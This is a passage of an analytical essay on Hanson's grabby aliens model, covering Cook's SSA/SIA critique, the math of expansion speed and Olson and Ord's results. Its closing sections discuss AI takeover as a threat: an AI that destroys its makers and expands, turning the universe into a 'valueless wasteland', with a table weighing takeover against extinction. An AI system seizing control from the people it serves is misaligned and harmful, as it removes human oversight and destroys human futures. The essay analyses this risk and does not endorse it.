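The SSA column for civilizations like ours uses the reference class that Cook attributes to Hanson and colleagues, so Cook gets the opposite answer to theirs using their own method. The best-fitting world in Cook's simulations, under both SIA and SSA with this class, has about 7,000 grabby civilizations per observable universe, five hard steps and no life around red dwarfs. But worlds that fit this well make up a small part of the prior, and SSA favours the many worlds in which we are alone.

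The SSA result weakens when long-lived planets are more likely to be habitable. Cook tries a prior for the maximum lifetime with a median of 500 billion years, and the probability that we are alone falls to about 58%. The update towards short lifetimes is still very strong. It moves the median to 7 billion years, although at most about 0.2% of the prior lies below that. With nearly flat priors on all the inputs and a higher minimum for the maximum lifetime, the probability that we are alone is 59% if the evidence is that we see no grabby civilizations, and 40% if it is only that we are not inside one. Cook concludes that someone certain that long-lived planets can host advanced life should expect grabby civilizations in our future. Under SIA, grabby civilizations are nearly certain whether or not red dwarf planets are habitable.

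### The charge of inconsistency

Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues change reference class partway through their argument. They estimate the number of hard steps from the time Earth has left, which compares us with observers on planets that last about as long as Earth. They then compare our arrival date with those of all civilizations, including any on planets that last for trillions of years.

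If we consistently compare humanity with life on planets like Earth, the estimate of several hard steps still holds, but the puzzle of humanity's earliness mostly disappears. Star formation is winding down, so nearly all the life that will ever arise on such planets will do so within about 50 billion years.

If we compare ourselves with all civilizations throughout, the number of hard steps is in doubt. Cook illustrates this with equal numbers of planets lasting 5 and 100 billion years, all formed at the same time, and with us appearing 4.5 billion years later. More hard steps would put more of the civilizations on the long-lived planets, and late in those planets' lives. Under the power law, our position is about 11 times less likely with two steps than with one, and about 160 times less likely with three than with one. So our date favours either few steps or short lifetimes, whereas the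 earliness argument needs both many steps and long lifetimes.

Hanson replied in July 2022, in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, that this repeats a condition already in the paper. Without a deadline, explaining human earliness requires accepting few steps or short planet lifetimes, and the paper offers grabby aliens as the alternative. He also objects that Cook's main priors favour low values. Their median for the maximum planet lifetime is about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the actual median planet lifetime at 5,000 billion years.

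His most important point is that our short-lived planet favours a low maximum lifetime in two ways. The weaker effect is that lowering the maximum by a factor of 100 leaves about a tenth as many planets to compare ours with, which makes ours ten times more likely. The stronger effect comes from the power law. Over Cook's full 4,000-fold range of lifetimes, it gives the longest-lived planets a 4,000-fold advantage with one hard step and a 16-million-fold advantage with two. (Hanson's post gives eight million, but 4,000 squared is 16 million.) Hanson argues that a deadline cancels the stronger effect, because it arrives before any planet has had its trillions of years. In Cook's run with longer lifetimes, about 60% of the final probability is on scenarios with less than one grabby civilization per observable universe, which is too few to create a deadline.

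Cook answered that the deadline effect is real but too weak, and that it appears only in a small part of the range of possible inputs. In a simplified model, Cook compared two worlds. One had about 5,200 grabby civilizations by 20 billion years after the Big Bang, enough to create a deadline. The other had shorter planet lifetimes and no deadline. The world with the deadline fitted our situation about 10,000 times worse. One reason is that long-lived planets can still have more time than Earth before the deadline. If planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the deadline falls at 20 billion, some of them get 15 billion years, three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, each of these planets is about 700 times more likely than Earth to complete them all. Cook conceded that there is other evidence for hard steps, and that ignoring it when setting the prior on their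 number had been naive.

Cook is right that the number of steps and the date have to be judged together. The chance of our situation is the chance that a civilization arises on a planet like Earth, multiplied by the chance that it then arises as late in the planet's life as we did. Hanson and colleagues' estimate from the time remaining uses only the second factor, which favours four steps over a single step by two or three to one. In Cook's example with two kinds of planet, the first factor favours a single step over four by about 7,600 to one. Hanson is right that a deadline would greatly reduce this imbalance, and that his paper allowed for the alternatives.

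But "cancels" is too strong, as his own paper shows. In that paper, the head start Cook describes also makes the Sun look unusually late among the stars that have produced civilizations so far. If most suitable stars formed late, as Hanson and colleagues assume, the head start shrinks but doesn't disappear.

Hanson's complaint about the priors has some merit, since the SSA result falls from 85% to 58% or lower when longer lifetimes get more weight. But 5,000 billion years is the lifetime of a typical star. Using it for habitable planets assumes that red dwarf planets stay habitable as long as their stars burn, which Kipping and Loeb dispute. So under SSA, the argument from earliness to grabby aliens depends heavily on an assumption about red dwarfs that still has no direct evidence.

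### Civilizations or observers

Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned why Hanson and colleagues treat humanity as a random draw from a list of civilizations, when under SSA and SIA the draw is normally from observers. Sampling civilizations gives one with a trillion people no more weight than one with a million. Cook avoids the problem by assuming that the number of observers per civilization, before any civilization becomes grabby, does not depend on the model's inputs.

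The problem returns once grabby civilizations have inhabitants. Lorec, in *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, asks why the sample should include only people in civilizations like ours. If conscious aliens fill the later universe, a deadline explains why no new civilizations start after a certain date, but not why Lorec was born before the expansion rather than into one of the vast populations that follow. Cook's widest reference class includes those populations and gives a slightly higher probability, 89%, that we are alone.

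Daniel Martin, one of Hanson's co-authors, answered the question about sampling in terms of bets. He imagines each civilization recording a prediction of its distance from the nearest grabby civilization, and an intergalactic council later comparing the predictions. The best strategy for this repeated game should also be the best one for humanity's single case. But allowing one bet per civilization assumes that civilizations are the right thing to count, because one bet per person would give more weight to populous ones.

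Martin's comparison with the Sleeping Beauty problem raises a further difficulty. In that puzzle, an experimenter wakes a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the sleeper cannot remember any earlier waking. Martin notes that if the sleeper bets at every waking and the winnings go into a single pot, the sleeper does best by treating heads as having a probability of one third, which is also the answer SIA gives. If civilizations in all possible universes pooled their bets in the same way, most of the bets would come from crowded universes, and Cook's SIA result would apply. Grabby aliens would then be very likely, though for a reason other than humanity's early date.

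## The empty sky, expansion speed and AI-driven expansion

Nobody has seen a region of the sky that aliens have visibly altered. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate expansion speed, the third number in their fit. Light from a new grabby civilization always reaches a distant observer before the civilization does, and the slower the civilization expands, the longer the observer can see it before it arrives.

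If we ignore the expansion of space, light from a civilization that starts 1 billion light-years away reaches us after 1 billion years. At 0.1c its frontier takes 10 billion years, so the civilization is visible for 9 billion years before it arrives. At 0.5c it is visible for 1 billion years, and at 0.9c for only 0.11 billion.

We can see a civilization that began T years ago if it started within T light-years of us. Expanding at speed s, it has reached us only if it started within T × s/c light-years. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a share (s/c)³ of the origins whose light could have reached us would already have brought aliens here. That share exceeds one half when s is above about 0.79c. Since we are not inside an alien region, those origins cannot have happened, and any others should be visible.

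### How strongly an empty sky counts against slow expansion

The chance of an empty sky also depends on how many civilizations there are. Hanson and colleagues set this number by treating today as a typical starting date for a grabby civilization. In their simulations, grabby civilizations already control a third to a half of space, on average, when a new one starts. Slower civilizations can fill that much space only if there are more of them, so a lower expansion speed means that there are more civilizations to see and that each is visible for longer.

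The model's assumptions lead to a simple formula. Let X be the expected number of possible origins close enough for their aliens to have reached a given place by now. The chance that the place is still free is e^(−X). The expected number whose light could have arrived is X(c/s)³, which leaves X[(c/s)³ − 1] that would be visible but not yet here. The chance of seeing none is e raised to minus that number. Averaged over all the dates when grabby civilizations start, the share that see an empty sky is

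(s/c)^(3η/(η + 3))

where η is the volume power in the simulations' time coordinate, three times the ordinary power n in most runs. The last column below uses n = 6, so η = 18.

| Expansion speed | Visible before arrival, from 1 billion light-years | Share of origins that would already have reached us | Share of new grabby civilizations that see an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 9 billion years | 0.1% | 0.3% |
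| c/3 | 2 billion years | 4% | 6% |
| 0.5c | 1 billion years | 13% | 17% |
| 0.75c | 0.33 billion years | 42% | 48% |
| 0.9c | 0.11 billion years | 73% | 76% |

The 6% figure at c/3 is consistent with Hanson and colleagues' conclusion that lower speeds are "greatly disfavored". The number of hard steps has little effect on these figures. Doubling the volume power from 6 to 12 lowers the figure at 0.5c from 17% to 15%.

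They go further and conclude that aliens expand at more than half of lightspeed. The evidence for that is weaker, because an empty sky is only about 4.5 times as likely at 0.9c as at 0.5c, compared with about 280 times as likely at 0.9c as at 0.1c. Someone who initially thought 0.1c a thousand times more plausible than 0.9c, for engineering reasons, should still favour 0.1c after seeing that the sky is empty.

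### What changes with speed

Halving the expansion speed halves the distances between civilizations but leaves the time until they meet unchanged. It doesn't affect humanity's earliness either, because speed does not appear in Equation 1.

Speed matters much more for the claim in the paper's title that quiet aliens are also rare. Quiet civilizations are those that never expand visibly. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, at lightspeed and a volume power of 6, there must be more than 10,000 of them for each grabby one before we should expect at least one other quiet civilization in the history of our galaxy. This ratio falls with the cube of the speed, because slower grabby civilizations are packed more densely. It is about 1,250 at 0.5c and about 10 at 0.1c. If grabby aliens were slow and we had somehow failed to notice them, most of the paper's case for pessimism about finding quiet neighbours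 would disappear.

Kipping and Loeb both took the figure of 10,000 to imply that humanity has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming grabby. Hanson replies in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that the grabby aliens paper gives no estimate of that chance. If our galaxy has never had another civilization, 10,000 is an upper limit on the number of quiet civilizations per grabby one, so humanity's chance could be high.

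Kipping's model, which has no hard steps, also depends on the cube of the expansion speed. Raising the speed from 0.1c to nearly lightspeed cuts the number of launches needed to fill half the universe by a factor of about a thousand, to one in every billion galaxies.

### An empty sky without the assumption that aliens exist

The mathematics supports the objection that an empty sky may mean there are no grabby aliens. Let N be the expected number of grabby origins whose light could have reached us, s the aliens' expansion speed and c the speed of light. The chance that none of the aliens has reached us is e^(−N(s/c)³), and the chance that we see none of the rest is e^(−N(1 − (s/c)³)). Multiplying the two gives e^(−N), which doesn't depend on s. If we don't assume in advance how common grabby aliens are, the empty sky is evidence that they are rare and gives no information about how fast they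 expand.

Hanson and colleagues can estimate the expansion speed only because they don't treat N as a free parameter. They assume that our date is typical, which fixes how full the universe is, so N must rise as the speed falls.

Olson and Ord (2021) use SIA in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*. They treat three things as unknown: how often civilizations like ours arise, the chance q that one expands across the cosmos, and the expansion speed. Their prior for how often civilizations arise is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude.

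Before accounting for the empty sky, under SIA we divide the prior probability of each expansion speed by the cube of that speed, and the prior probability of each value of q by q, because slow or rare expansion leaves more room for civilizations like ours to arise. Someone who thought 0.1c and 0.9c equally likely would become 99.9% sure that the speed is 0.1c.

A search that finds nothing pushes the estimated expansion speed back up, since slow expansion implies many visible civilizations. A search certain to detect every visible civilization would exactly cancel the shift toward slow expansion and restore even odds. If the search would have detected only half of them, the probability of 0.1c falls to 63%, and if only a tenth, to 88%. Since even a perfect search only returns people to their initial beliefs about speed, an empty sky under SIA never provides the positive evidence for fast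 expansion that Hanson and colleagues draw from it.

The estimate of q stays the same however many galaxies astronomers check. If someone starts with even odds between a 50% and a 0.5% chance of expanding, SIA makes the lower figure 100 times as likely as the higher one. Olson and Ord say only the start of humanity's own expansion would reverse this shift. They also find that SIA makes every independent obstacle on the way to expansion look worse, including the risk of extinction.

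They propose a test of this pessimistic result. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to nearby stars, aims for 0.2c. If much faster travel proves practical, SIA's prediction of low speeds fails, and its pessimistic conclusion about survival becomes less credible. However, SIA predicts low speeds only if existing observations would have missed most expanding civilizations, a question Olson and Ord leave open. Hanson and colleagues argue that visible alien regions would typically look much larger than the full moon. If they are right, SIA makes almost no prediction about speed, and we would learn little about our chances of survival from fast spacecraft.

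### Whether aliens could travel that fast

Kipping objects that nobody could falsify a claim that aliens expand at near lightspeed. Hanson answers that if we ever see them, we could confirm a high speed as easily as a low one. He adds that long before then, we will learn how fast travel can be from engineering studies and our own spacecraft.

Kipping's point applies to expansion at exactly lightspeed, because we would first see such a civilization when it arrived. It is weaker at 0.9c, where the formula above implies that about a quarter of new grabby civilizations would see another. Observing a single slowly expanding alien region would also refute the assumption that all such regions expand quickly.

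Loeb argues that travel near lightspeed needs unrealistic amounts of energy and unrealistic shielding. Hanson replies that these aliens would be millions to billions of years more advanced than us, that promising designs already exist for travel at 0.15c, and that the high speed is inferred from data rather than assumed. But that inference still has to be weighed against how plausible such a speed was before seeing the data, and Loeb's objection is about that plausibility.

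The energy problem is less serious for small machines than for crewed ships. A kilogram moving at 0.5c has about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules of kinetic energy, 14 times as much as at 0.15c. At 0.9c it has over 100 times as much as at 0.15c. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) considers probes of about 10 kilograms, launched by civilizations with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ watts of power. In 1 to 14 seconds, such a civilization would produce enough energy to bring one probe to 0.5c, although real launches waste energy and the probe also has to slow down at its destination.

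The shielding problem is harder to dismiss. At 0.5c, a dust grain weighing a millionth of a gram hits with the energy of about 3 kilograms of TNT. Machines help mainly because their makers can send thousands and accept that most will be lost. Ivliev also cites a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who argue that a civilization capable of interstellar travel could probably colonize other galaxies. But Ivliev's own estimates use speeds of only 0.01c to 0.1c. Expansion by machine probes would take far fewer resources, which makes it more likely, but this doesn't show that half of lightspeed is practical.

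The frontier also moves more slowly than the probes, because each settlement needs time to gather energy and build more probes. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, lists this delay alongside the limits of the spacecraft. The delay greatly slows expansion between stars but hardly affects expansion between galaxies. A 10-light-year trip at 0.5c takes 20 years, so a 500-year stop afterwards cuts the average speed to about 0.02c. A trip of 10 million light-years at the same speed takes 20 million years, so even a million-year stop only lowers the average to 0.48c.

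### Expansion that is hard to see

Hanson and colleagues allow that grabby civilizations might change their regions too subtly for us to have noticed. If these civilizations still prevent others from arising, the deadline applies and can explain human earliness. But the empty sky then puts no limit on their expansion speed. Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders between alien regions and untouched space. Slower expansion would leave more of these borders to find.

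Ivliev proposes a different form of quiet expansion. Once a civilization has AI that can run mines, factories and repairs beyond its home planet, it can cheaply send probes to other stars as archives, observatories and backups. At 0.01c, the probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Ivliev expects them to be small, stay dormant for long periods and give off little waste heat. We might therefore miss an expansion already under way, which weakens the argument from an empty sky.

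Ivliev expects these probes to preserve and observe life, so new civilizations could still arise around them. Unlike grabby aliens, the probes would therefore set no deadline for civilizations to appear, and they would not explain why humans appeared early. SIA lowers the probability of fast expansion only because such expansion removes places where observers like us could arise, so this penalty would not apply to the probes. On SIA, a universe full of tolerant, quiet civilizations is more probable than one full of grabby civilizations, other things being equal.

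The main difficulty is that everyone has to stay quiet. Ivliev rejects the idea that all advanced civilizations stay at home, because a small minority with different values could settle a large region. The same argument counts against everyone staying quiet. A single faction that used most of its stars' energy would be visible from far away, and Hanson and colleagues expect competition to favour those who expand and use more resources. A quiet majority would have to be able to stop such factions across millions of light-years.

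Because nobody has found probes from an old civilization with this technology, Ivliev concludes that none arose close enough to reach us. That is also uncertain, since searches for small artifacts in the Solar System have barely begun.

### AI as an explanation for the silence

Ivliev discusses two proposals that AI itself explains why we see no aliens. Michael Garrett argues that AI may destroy civilizations before they settle other planets. Sergey Popov argues that civilizations will hand their largest decisions to AI, which will see no good reason to expand across the galaxy if the main motive is prestige.

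Garrett's proposal leaves out what happens to the AI. An AI capable of destroying its makers might survive them and have its own uses for energy and matter. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* predicts that artificial general intelligence would by default turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland", up to borders defended by distant alien superintelligences. In Hanson and colleagues' model, such an AI is a grabby civilization. AI takeover can therefore explain an empty sky only if the AI nearly always collapses, stays at home or expands invisibly.

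In Olson and Ord's result about survival, q is the chance that a civilization like ours leads to cosmic expansion, including expansion by an AI that replaced its makers. SIA therefore raises the probability of futures in which nothing from Earth expands, but it gives no similar reason to expect a takeover by an expanding AI.

Popov's proposal works only if AI systems everywhere reach the same decision. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on an agent's goals, and that an AI meant to preserve life or knowledge would have good reason to send backups to other stars.

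### What AI puts at stake

In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson describes a common view among today's elites that poor choices about matters such as AI could end civilization and destroy all future value in the universe. The loss would be that large only if no one else used the space humanity left behind. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, an essay on what discovering nearby aliens would mean for ethics, argues that another civilization would use it. Most of what humanity gained by surviving and expanding would then be a loss to someone else.

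That conclusion assumes that aliens would use the space about as well as we would. It also treats extinction and AI takeover alike, although they affect neighbouring alien civilisations differently. Suppose a galaxy is worth 1 if humanity or a successor with similar values settles it, 0.5 if aliens do, and 0 if it stays empty or goes to an AI with worthless goals.

| What happens on Earth | Value per galaxy if space would otherwise stay empty | Value per galaxy if aliens would otherwise fill it |
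|---|---|---|
| Humanity or a like-minded successor expands | 1 | 1 |
| Humanity dies out and leaves no successor | 0 | 0.5 |
| An AI with worthless goals takes over and expands | 0 | 0 |

In an otherwise empty universe, takeover by an expanding AI is as bad as extinction from another cause. In a crowded universe, such extinction is half as bad, but an AI takeover is as bad as before because the AI also keeps the aliens out. So the more likely grabby aliens are, the more important it is to prevent this kind of takeover compared with other causes of extinction. If aliens would fill space with something worse than nothing, such as great suffering, extinction from another cause is worse than the takeover.

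The choice between SSA and SIA largely determines which column applies. SSA favours our being alone in Cook's main results, while SIA makes grabby neighbours almost certain. In one of Cook's examples, there are about 150 grabby civilizations per observable universe, expanding at 0.85c, and a civilization from Earth would end up with about half the volume it could have had without rivals.

Cook suggests designing artificial general intelligence to reduce the chance of conflict with other grabby civilizations, which AI would presumably also control. Most of what people do today will have no effect on an encounter with another grabby civilization, because we would probably not see one for hundreds of millions of years. AI design could still matter then, because humanity may hand control of its future to an AI whose values, commitments and way of making decisions stay fixed from then on. If no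 other grabby civilizations exist, this work would achieve nothing in space, though it might still help AI systems on Earth avoid conflict with each other.

*why asi might preserve its progenitors*, a LessWrong post, argues that an artificial superintelligence might treat humanity differently if it expects to encounter other intelligences, and cites the grabby aliens model as a reason to expect them. This argument needs only a non-negligible probability that such observers exist, and even the SSA result least favourable to aliens in Cook's main table gives a 5% chance that we are not alone in the observable universe. It is harder to judge whether an AI would care what aliens think of it if it would not meet them for hundreds of millions of years.

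The economist Wim Naudé recommends developing AI faster as a precaution. One of his arguments relies on the dark forest hypothesis, which holds that civilizations hide or attack because they cannot trust each other. The other relies on an imperative to colonize the galaxy.

The grabby aliens model gives little reason to hurry. If a civilization expands for a billion years before meeting its neighbours, starting 100 years later reduces its final volume by roughly three ten-millionths. Even a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of losing everything to a badly designed AI would reduce its expected volume by more than that. In Cook's best-fitting world, the chance that light from a grabby civilization first reaches Earth in the next century is about one in 20 million, so an attack in the near future, which would be a better reason to hurry, is very unlikely.
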